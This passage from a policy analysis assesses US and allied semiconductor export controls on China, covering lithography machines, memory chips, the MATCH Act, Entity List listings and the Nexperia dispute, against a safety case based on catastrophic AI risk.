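In 2019, the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. This ban has the best safety case of the rules on tools. EUV machines are worth buying only for advanced chips, and a country without them can still make car and appliance chips and buy finished phone processors from abroad. The ban has also held. McGuire cites ASML's chief executive as saying China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines.

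The ban does less well on neutrality, because neither government has published terms on which China could buy an EUV machine. Under Barnett's approach, a country that was likely to accept inspections could qualify. To justify the ban by catastrophic risk, the Dutch government would have to make China a similar offer, even if it expected China to refuse.

The current rules on immersion machines mostly depend on the buyer. American and allied rules bar the most accurate models from all of China, but less accurate ones, including the model that made up most of the 2024 sales, can go to Chinese factories that do not make advanced chips. In principle, restricting sales by buyer separates dangerous uses from ordinary ones better than a country-wide ban would, but it works only if officials know what each factory makes.

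McGuire argues that controls on specific companies and factories cannot keep up, because Chinese companies build factories quickly and spread them across affiliates. SMIC describes new sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre projects, but he says evidence suggests that they are working well below 28 nanometres. Some factories linked to Huawei are across the street from factories on the Entity List. He wants country-wide controls on every tool that can help make advanced chips, because such controls are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances to divert a machine after it arrives.

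The estimate for a single machine supports part of his argument. If two diverted machines could print a year's supply of Huawei's AI chips, inspectors who caught nine diversions out of ten would still fail. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies that American suppliers could not sell to. But many of those sales were legal under the allies' looser rules, which the allies could tighten without banning sales to every factory in China.

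The estimate also undermines the case for his remedy, a country-wide ban, which would not remove the several hundred machines China already has. Even ten times Huawei's 2026 target would require only about 17 machines on the central assumptions and 140 on the most pessimistic ones. The ban would therefore do little for years to limit accelerator production, but it would immediately affect new factories for mature chips.

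Some of McGuire's supporters may want that. He recommends controlling all tools that handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced factories and most mature ones use, partly to slow China's growth in mature chips. By his figures, China made 34% of the world's mature chips in 2023 and will make 47% in 2027. A government can reasonably worry about depending on one supplier for car chips, but that worry is unrelated to what AI might do.

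ASML replies that a ban would speed up China's development of substitutes. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them, though it would take time. ASML has a financial interest in this argument, since it sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

The argument is still plausible, particularly for immersion machines. A Chinese toolmaker needs customers who will buy an inferior machine and help to improve it. Mature factories have little reason to do so as long as they can buy from ASML. A country-wide ban would push all of them to Chinese suppliers, and the revenue would pay for better machines. AEI reports that SMIC is already testing a Chinese-made immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips, and using multipatterning to reach 7 nanometres.

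ASML's estimate of 10 to 15 years suggests that substitution is slow, though the estimate is for the company's best machines, not its older ones. McGuire says a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. But by the 2030s the ban could still have helped create the unmonitored supply chain described earlier.

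A supporter of the strict view could accept these drawbacks to stop China's production from growing in the 2030s, but would also have to explain why the restriction should stop at immersion machines. By the formula above, dry machines could in principle print the lines of a 7-nanometre chip if a factory halved the spacing twice. Poor overlay and the many extra exposures for contacts and cuts would make this very inefficient, but people once said much the same about making 7-nanometre chips with immersion. A rule that covers every tool a determined factory could use to make an AI chip would cover most of the industry.

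The three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Contribution and effect | Separability and cost | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | Strong; China has no EUV machines and no near substitute | Few uses outside advanced chips | Strong, if China could qualify by accepting inspection |
| Immersion ban for advanced factories only | Depends on catching a handful of diverted machines | Leaves mature factories alone | Good in principle, but needs better inspection |
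| Immersion ban for the whole country | Slow, because of the machines already there | Stops sales for car, appliance and industrial chips | Weak at present |

Better inspection would improve the second rule more than a longer list of tools would. A seller could make each sale conditional on factory visits, samples of the finished chips and access to the machine's exposure records. A factory that claims to make 28-nanometre chips should not need dozens of exposures for its finest layers. The records would not be conclusive, because some 28-nanometre processes also expose a few layers twice and an owner could alter the files. Chip samples would help to catch a factory that altered them. If a factory rejected these terms, the safety argument would support refusing to sell it the machine.

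### Servicing the machines already in China

Because the installed machines are sufficient, their maintenance matters more than new sales. Lithography machines need regular calibration, software and spare parts. AEI says they need specialised maintenance about every six months. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the work as constant, with ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at customers' factories.

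American companies stopped servicing equipment at advanced Chinese factories after the 2022 rules. The Netherlands and Japan have mostly let their companies continue, including at sites that belong to SMIC and Huawei. A government could end this work without banning any sales to mature factories, and could allow it again if the factory's owner accepted inspection.

Estimates of what would happen next differ widely. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group in Washington, says that ending service and tightening sales restrictions could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect tools in advanced factories to stop working within a year, but it doubts this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and live in China. If ASML withdrew, the factories could hire these engineers or the subcontractors who already do some of the servicing.

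Replacing parts would be harder. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply some replacements, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk expects China to have the most difficulty with lithography, and writes that if the ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

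The number of machines again weakens the restriction. If a country has several hundred machines and needs only 2 to 14 of them for AI chips, it can take parts from the others. It would eventually run short of lasers, but production of phone chips and other civilian products would suffer first, and a factory owner who prioritized accelerators could probably keep making them for a long time.

Withdrawing service would also remove foreign engineers from the factories whose work a safety policy most needs to observe. A conditional licence would avoid this by letting ASML maintain a machine as long as the owner admits inspectors and reports how many AI chips the machine prints. China might reject the offer, and the Dutch government would have to be willing to end service if an owner refused. But such a licence meets the conditions of necessity and neutrality better than automatic denial does,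 because it targets the dangerous production and gives the owner a way to keep the service.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

Multipatterning replaces some lithography with etching and deposition, so a factory without EUV needs more etching and deposition tools. These tools are a possible target for restrictions, but a poor one for a policy justified by catastrophic AI risk, because they are used to make almost every kind of chip. Chinese versions are also already at or near the level that advanced production requires, according to ChinaTalk, even if their makers cannot supply enough of them. A ban would therefore speed up the switch to Chinese tools already under way.

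Inspection and measuring tools may be a more effective target. McGuire writes that American and allied companies supply the whole market. Multipatterning depends on measuring whether each exposure landed in the right place, so a factory with poor measuring tools would make many more faulty chips. Because yield has the largest effect in the calculation above, better inspection tools could add more accelerators than another lithography machine would. But car-chip factories also use such tools, so the safety case again justifies restricting only tool models specific to advanced production and sales to factories that refuse inspection.

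### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would settle many of these questions. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets and says the bill aims to close gaps that leave American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April 2026, covered all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It likewise covered all tools for cryogenic etching, for cobalt deposition, and for making the vertical connections through a chip. Officials would deny licences to sell these tools anywhere in China. The bill exempted existing factories that foreign companies own and operate there.

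The bill also barred sales and service to any Chinese factory making advanced chips, and to all facilities of SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker, whatever those facilities made. The ban extended to their affiliates and their partners in joint ventures or research agreements. A Hua Hong factory that made only appliance chips would have lost its suppliers, even if it was willing to accept inspectors. The bill defined service to include repairs, training, software updates and remote advice.

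Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the United States would have used the foreign direct product rule to impose its own controls on their companies.

Manufacturers and allied governments objected, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower text. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the new text dropped the country-wide limits on cryogenic etching but kept those on immersion machines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 days. It replaces outright denial of sales with a presumption of denial. Service at the covered factories would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse one. The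 amendment also removes the clauses that named Huawei and Hua Hong and covered their business partners, though it would still apply to any Huawei factory that made advanced chips.

The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, Baumgartner offered another version for the annual defence bill. It keeps the 240 days and has officials consult allies when they choose which tools to cover (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

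| Clause | April bill | Committee version | Does the safety argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and other tools specific to advanced chips | Denied country-wide | Presumption of denial country-wide | Yes, with terms for lifting it |
| All immersion machines | Denied country-wide | Presumption of denial country-wide | No, because it includes machines for mature chips |
| Cryogenic etching, cobalt and vertical-connection tools | Denied country-wide | No longer named | Not as a group; most have other uses |
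| Sales to advanced factories | Denied | Presumption of denial | Yes, for factories that refuse inspection |
| Service at covered factories | Denied | Licence required, outcome open | Yes in the committee version, if officials use the licences to gain inspections |
| Facilities of named firms that make only mature chips | Covered, with their partners | Mostly removed | No |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | Only for the clauses that pass |
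| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Yes, because it forces a review |

These versions refer to military affairs, the balance of power and a level playing field for companies, but none gives catastrophic risk as a reason. The committee version forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies". CNAS (2026), the think tank behind the earlier smuggling estimate, also supports the bill as a way to maintain the American lead in AI compute.

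Whichever reason one prefers, the deadline gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. They did so when the Netherlands took until September 2024 to extend its controls. They had bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and they bought about 90 in 2024. At that rate they could buy another 59 during a 240-day negotiation. The text includes an instruction to guard against stockpiling but leaves the method to officials. A quick agreement on inspection and service at advanced factories would avoid much of this problem, because a buyer cannot stockpile years of maintenance as easily as machines.

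Senator Ruben Gallego has called the bill too broad and said that Congress may postpone it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and the Dutch government opposes it. A version limited to what the safety argument justifies would keep the EUV ban, the limits on sales to advanced factories and the licences for service. It would drop the country-wide ban on immersion machines and set out for officials what a factory must do to get a licence.

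## Memory: high-bandwidth, ordinary and storage chips

A country that can make AI processors still needs memory fast enough to supply them with data. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the ordinary working memory of phones, computers and servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM chips. NAND, or flash, is storage that keeps data without power. The United States restricts sales of HBM and of tools for making all three types of memory, but the three contribute very differently to frontier AI.

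### Why accelerators need stacked memory

To build HBM, a factory makes DRAM chips, etches thousands of holes through each one and fills the holes with metal. It then grinds the chips thin and bonds eight or more of them on top of a base chip. The metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry signals up and down the stack. Because the stack sits beside the processor, the two can share far more wires than a circuit board could carry. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), each stack of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, holds 24 to 36 gigabytes and moves 1,024 bits at a time, at least 9.2 billion times a second. That comes to about 1,200 gigabytes a second.

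The need to read a model's weights again for every token, which gave the H20 its advantage, sets an upper limit on how fast a model can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

The table applies this to the 70-gigabyte model from the section on accelerators, with one user and typical speeds for each kind of memory.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second |
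|---|---|---|
| One fast solid-state drive (NAND) | 14 | 0.2 |
| A server with 12 channels of ordinary DRAM | 614 | 9 |
| An accelerator with six HBM3E stacks | 7,200 | 103 |

Serving many users at once helps, but the chip also stores data about each conversation, which it must reread for every token and cannot share between users. This data can take up tens of gigabytes for a long document, so bandwidth matters a great deal for AI agents that work on one task for hours.

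Training reuses each weight many times, so it depends more on arithmetic speed, but it also needs a lot of fast memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights and the running totals used to adjust them. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, more than 30 of the largest HBM3E stacks, before counting intermediate results. The limit in the table also applies when models generate text during training by trial and reward.

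### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security used bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, to define the memory it wanted to control. It chose density so that buyers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Exporting a stack to China requires a licence if its density is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that.

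The threshold clearly separates HBM from other memory. An HBM3E stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 10. The fastest graphics memory is below 1. An ordinary DRAM chip is below 0.1, so a phone maker would not come near the limit by accident.

By default, the bureau refuses licences to Chinese-owned companies and approves them for foreign-owned companies operating in China. It also made an exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. According to CSIS, officials meant this to allow HBM2, which first appeared in 2016, for uses other than AI chips. Under the exception, the seller must be from the United States or an allied country and must ship the stacks directly to the site that will package them with a processor. Some packaging sites must send the finished products back to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. If more than 1% are missing and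 the seller cannot explain why, it must report the gap within 60 days.

Counting stacks in this way is close to what a safety policy needs. Every standard accelerator contains several stacks, so an inspector who knows how many a company received can estimate how many accelerators it made. The bureau uses this method only for old memory, but it could offer newer HBM to a Chinese chip designer that accounted for every stack and reported who bought the accelerators.

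### CXMT's progress

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to replace the imports. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the plans as saying that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production is possible in 2027.

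One of the sources told Reuters that CXMT's product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. That is a serious competitive weakness because Samsung has already moved on to HBM4, but it is much less reassuring about catastrophic risk, since Nvidia's H100 uses HBM3 and is fast enough for frontier training.

Memory now seems to be limiting Chinese production of accelerators. Reuters' sources said that chip designers could not get enough of it to increase output, and that some were paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose. Memory has become expensive everywhere, so the controls explain only part of that increase. In April, AEI had considered processor chips the tightest limit on Chinese AI hardware. Both assessments may have been right when they were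 made, because a company that gets more processors soon runs short of the other components it needs.

Poor yields may not keep the control effective for long. Suppose Huawei wants memory for 800,000 accelerators a year, each with 128 gigabytes, as the Ascend 910C reportedly has. Each accelerator needs six 24-gigabyte stacks, so the total is 4.8 million stacks, containing 38 million DRAM chips. If only a quarter of the stacks work, CXMT needs 154 million chips. At about 530 chips per wafer, that is 24,000 wafers a month, compared with about 9,000 at SK Hynix's yield. The world's DRAM factories process well over a million wafers a month and CXMT earns 10% of DRAM revenue, so it probably processes more than 100,000. It would run short of equipment for making vias, bonding and testing long before it ran short of DRAM.

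HBM still passes the test more clearly than any other kind of memory. It contributes directly to frontier compute, has few ordinary uses, and is scarce enough in China for the restriction to have an effect. The restriction falls short on neutrality, because it gives Chinese companies no way to qualify for newer stacks.

Opponents can reply, as ASML does about lithography, that the control is creating the industry it is supposed to prevent. Reuters' sources expect CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents, and hardly anyone would buy an inferior, more expensive product if Samsung could sell them its own HBM3E. The argument is stronger for HBM than for EUV machines, because CXMT is already close to a usable product. However, CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so the December 2024 control cannot be the only cause. The control probably gains a year or two, and a safety policy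 would have to use that time to negotiate the accounting described above, while foreign stacks are still worth having.

There is a safety reason for refusing China loose HBM stacks while considering sales of the H200, which comes with HBM3E attached. The seller of a finished accelerator knows how powerful it is and can fit it with location checks, whereas loose stacks go into accelerators that no foreign inspector will see.

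### Ordinary DRAM

American rules let a Chinese phone maker buy ordinary DRAM, but they require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that produce "advanced-node" DRAM. The rules originally defined this as DRAM with a half-pitch (roughly half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less. The bureau found that factories could greatly improve their memory while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nanometres, by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking the chips.

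In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore switched to two tests for DRAM, and meeting either was enough for a chip to be covered. The first was a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, and the second was a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The second test divides the capacity of all the layers in a stack by the area of one layer. An eight-layer, 24-gigabyte stack holds 192 gigabits on about 120 square millimetres, or 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, which is more than five times the limit. The bureau amended its December changes the following month in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

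The test that covers stacks is useful for a safety policy, but the cell-size test also covers better memory for phones and laptops. Targeting the steps that turn ordinary DRAM into HBM would be more precise. CSIS reports that the December package restricted advanced machines for making through-silicon vias across all of China but tried to leave older ones available for mature chips. The April version of the MATCH Act would have covered all tools for depositing and etching these vias, both advanced and older.

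Supporters of broader controls have a good reply: HBM can only be as good as the DRAM inside it. Smaller cells allow more capacity and use less power, and every improvement CXMT makes for laptops will eventually reach its AI memory. A factory could also add stacking equipment later without attracting much attention. These points justify inspecting advanced DRAM factories and refusing tools to those that won't admit inspectors, but not keeping tools from the whole industry. On the estimate above, CXMT already has several times the wafers that Huawei's target requires, so stopping it from building more factories would mainly affect phones and computers.

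### NAND storage

AI developers store training data and copies of their models on NAND, but a processor can't work directly from it at a useful speed. At 0.2 tokens per second, the drive in the table would take about an hour and a half to write a 1,000-token answer. Developers can use hard disks or ordinary commercial drives for storage, and a shortage would not limit how much they could train.

NAND makers increase capacity by stacking layers of memory cells on a single chip. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, lists 128 layers as the point at which NAND counts as advanced and triggers the controls on tools. Leading manufacturers passed that number long ago, so the limit covers the storage in ordinary new phones. The April version of the MATCH Act also includes cryogenic etching tools, which are used mainly to cut the deep, narrow holes that run through all the layers.

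Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the main Chinese producer, has become a technical leader despite the controls. It makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license its patents. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to require government approval for exports of the bonding technology.

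That proposal also contains the best evidence against exempting NAND. Chinese officials classified the technology as AI chip design and extended the rule to DRAM. Bonding wafers directly, without solder, is a promising way to build taller and faster HBM stacks, so YMTC could use skills it learned making storage chips to make AI memory, and fund the work with its storage revenue.

The point about skills justifies monitoring how YMTC uses its bonding lines and restricting tools for any line that starts stacking DRAM. The point about revenue gives no reason to single out NAND, because any profitable company could invest its earnings in AI hardware, including one that makes car chips or televisions. A government worried about YMTC's income should also want YMTC's foreign competitors to keep operating in China, which American policy is making harder.

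### The Korean factories in China

The memory controls affect South Korean companies both as suppliers of HBM and as owners of factories in China. SK Hynix had 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. Samsung was Huawei's most important HBM supplier before the December 2024 rule. Both companies own large factories in China. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian factory from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal.

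These factories need American equipment, and Washington has steadily reduced their freedom to import it:

| Period | Permission |
|---|---|
| From October 2022 | The United States waived its new equipment controls for foreign-owned factories |
| 2023 | The Commerce Department expanded SK Hynix's "validated end user" status, a standing exemption from individual licences |
| August 2025 | The department called the exemptions a "Biden-era loophole" and announced their withdrawal |
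| From the end of 2025 | Annual licences allow certain equipment in limited quantities, but none for upgrades or expansion |

The last two steps come from AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) and Nam's *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that the companies are nevertheless spending more on their Chinese NAND factories through 2027 and upgrading existing lines.

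In 2026 SK Hynix asked for permission to fill an empty cleanroom at Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York and wanted income from Dalian to help pay for them. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, maintained that the United States did not want more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China. SK Hynix also had to negotiate a separate licence to keep the existing factory running in 2027.

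In early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site. In *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who blame the American controls. The stalled licences clearly mattered, but Solidigm had also stopped considering a stock market listing because of market conditions, so it may have struggled to raise the money anyway.

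The safety argument does not support refusing equipment for the Dalian factory. It makes storage chips, and its owner, a company from an allied country, already reports to American officials. The Wuxi factory is a closer case because it makes DRAM, but a licence could allow upgrades there on condition that SK Hynix installs no stacking equipment and lets inspectors check. China could seize the factories, or their engineers could move to CXMT. Those risks have existed since the factories opened, and they justify keeping records of the most sensitive tools. The MATCH Act is more lenient towards such factories than the present licences, since its country-wide controls exempt existing foreign-owned ones.

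### What broad controls would cost during a shortage

Limiting the supply of ordinary memory would be particularly expensive during the present shortage, because makers of phones and computers already compete for it with AI data centres. If broad controls on tools and servicing eventually halved CXMT's output, the world would lose about 5% of its DRAM supply, assuming CXMT's share of output matches its share of revenue. DRAM prices would then rise by about 10% if buyers cut their purchases by 0.5% for each 1% increase in price. Buyers of cheap phones would be affected most, because memory makes up more of the cost of those phones. Samsung and SK Hynix would earn more on each chip, but they could not use their Chinese factories to replace the lost supply unless the US government let them expand those factories. CXMT would also recover part of its lost revenue through higher prices for the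 chips it still made.

The HBM control has almost none of these costs. No phone or laptop needs the restricted memory, and Samsung can probably find other buyers for what it would have sold to Huawei as long as demand from American data centres stays this high.

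## Company listings and mature chips

The Entity List restricts sales to named companies, whereas the controls on accelerators, lithography machines and memory restrict products that officials can measure. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company almost anything American, whether or not it relates to AI. Controls on mature chips also have little to do with frontier AI.

### What an Entity List entry does

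Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies go on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), they need "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe a company has acted, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after the company has changed its behaviour.

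Suppliers usually need a licence to sell a listed company any item subject to American export rules, including spare parts and software that other Chinese companies can buy freely. The listing restricts only what the company can buy, so Americans can still buy its products unless another law forbids it.

The bureau can make an entry wider or narrower. It gave nine of the companies it listed in December 2024 a "Footnote 5" designation, which applies the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment from other countries. SMIC has the same designation, but the bureau reviews applications case by case if the goods are for making chips on 200-millimetre wafers, an older size used for mature chips. Another chipmaker, Wuhan Xinxin, can receive some less advanced equipment without an individual licence. These exceptions separate frontier chips from ordinary ones within a single company, as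 a safety policy should.

### The 140 companies listed in December 2024

The notice gives a reason for each of the 140 entries, so the table covers all of them, grouped by the bureau's stated reason. The entries represent fewer than 140 separate businesses because the bureau listed many subsidiaries individually. Eleven entries have "Skyverse" in their names and nine have "Naura".

| Stated reason | Entries | Examples | Does the safety argument support listing them? |
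|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips, or helping others to | 16 | SMIC's research arm, SwaySure, SiCarrier | Yes, where the chips are accelerators or their memory |
| Helping to make chips for military use | 110 | Naura, Piotech, Skyverse | Not for that reason alone |
| Developing lithography with advanced factories that make military chips | 7 | Dongfang Jingyuan | Possibly, if the machines are for accelerators |
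| Risk of passing American goods to listed companies | 4 | Huafeng Test & Control | Only if the goods reach accelerator factories |
| Buying foreign chip companies to move their production to China | 3 | Wingtech, Wise Road Capital | No |

Ten of the 16 companies in the first row are listed because they might help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, so these ten have the clearest connection to frontier compute. But the bureau's definition of advanced chips includes phone processors and storage memory, so officials would still have to show what each factory makes.

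Many of the 110 companies listed for military reasons supply tools, gases or design software to chip factories. Some probably help make accelerators too, and the government may have unpublished evidence of this. The safety argument would then apply to sales for factories that make accelerators, but it would not justify refusing Naura an American valve for a machine that will make appliance chips.

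None of the 140 is a frontier AI developer. The bureau listed one, Zhipu, the following month, and said that its research was advancing China's military modernisation. A developer decides what to train and whether to publish the weights, so listing one could be a direct response to dangerous conduct. But a listing has limited effect in practice, because country-wide rules already restrict the accelerators a Chinese developer most wants, the export rules do not cover published software, and Zhipu built its later model, GLM-5, to run on Chinese chips.

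A listing could still be a useful penalty. The government could list a developer that released a dangerous model without testing it, and remove the company once it accepted tests. Companies can already apply for removal, but no published safety standard requires officials to agree. The list also covers only foreign companies, so to meet the condition of neutrality, the United States would need an equivalent penalty for American developers.

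### The 50% affiliates rule

A listing originally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary until officials noticed. This is one of the evasions McGuire complains about. On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule counts indirect holdings and adds together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a firm and another owned 25%, the firm would face restrictions even though neither controlled it.

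The rule closes a gap that matters for safety policy, because Huawei could otherwise order restricted goods through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. But it applies regardless of what the subsidiary makes or why its parent is on the list. A narrower version would cover only subsidiaries of companies listed for their role in frontier compute, and only their purchases of accelerators, HBM and equipment for making advanced chips.

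The United States suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, a decision that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the trade talks. The two governments traded relief from each other's restrictions, rather than the inspections or limits on training for which a government could reasonably exchange a safety measure.

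### Nexperia

The affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks, but in that time it contributed to a crisis at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes transistors, diodes and other basic components. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, one of the three companies listed for buying foreign chipmakers, and Wingtech's owner, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

Nexperia's managers had been talking to the Dutch government since late 2023 about reducing the company's dependence on China. Zhang resisted changes that would have shielded the company from American restrictions, according to van Gerven (2025) in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. American officials told the Dutch on 12 June 2025 that Zhang would almost certainly have to be replaced, as shown by court papers described in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

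On 30 September, the day after the American rule came out, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. This let him block decisions that might move Nexperia's production or knowledge abroad. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) reports that on 4 October China banned the company's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain components, and that on 7 October a Dutch court suspended Zhang and put nearly all the voting rights in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

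The Chinese ban did the most immediate damage. Nexperia has a large factory in Hamburg but did much of its assembly in China. About 70% of its shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In late October Honda stopped work at a Mexican factory that had made more than 190,000 vehicles the year before. It also cut production in the United States and Canada, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Honda halts production at Mexico plant amid chip shortage*, which reported both changes.

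On 7 November Honda lowered its annual profit forecast from ¥700 billion to ¥550 billion, partly because of the shortage, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025). EVMagz puts the shortage's cost to Honda at ¥150 billion, or about $1 billion.

By then the trade deal had eased the dispute. China agreed to let exports resume, and the United States suspended its rule. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive response to China's goodwill.

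Nexperia remained divided in 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an investigation into the company in February, and the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a severely disrupted production chain and a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest. The Chinese unit has since found other suppliers. In November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Later that month, Wingtech said it would appeal against new court measures that carry penalties of up to €300 million (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

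Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, equal to more than half of its 2025 revenue, because it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

The American rule's share of the blame for this is disputed. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans told parliament that no other country had instructed him to act, and he blamed Zhang's conduct. The court was separately concerned that Zhang had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of them. China chose to retaliate, and the American rule had not yet cut off Nexperia's supplies when the car plants stopped, because it had a 60-day grace period.

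But the rule clearly added to the pressure. The court found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says the government had tried to get Nexperia an exemption. Even if the United States caused only a small part of the cost to Dutch and Japanese companies, it gained no protection from dangerous AI in return. Karremans wrote of China's ban that export control is a non-proliferation instrument that governments should use as precisely as possible, and the affiliates rule did not meet that standard either.

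### Reasons to restrict mature chips

Supporters of restrictions on mature chips can cite the same episode as evidence of a dangerous dependence on China. A country that dominates the supply of cheap components can stop foreign factories by withholding them, and China's share of mature chip production is growing. This is a serious problem, but denying China chipmaking tools would not have helped Honda, because the missing components came from an assembly plant. Stockpiles, second suppliers and assembly plants in other countries would have helped. Honda blamed its practice of buying some components from a single supplier.

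Another concern is subsidies. If they let Chinese factories sell below cost for years, foreign competitors may close, leaving buyers without other suppliers. Restricting tools could slow the construction of new Chinese factories, but it would also reduce the income of American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers and raise prices for companies that use the chips. Governments can instead protect their own chipmakers with tariffs or purchasing rules. In 2022, for example, the US Congress voted to stop federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, starting in December 2027.

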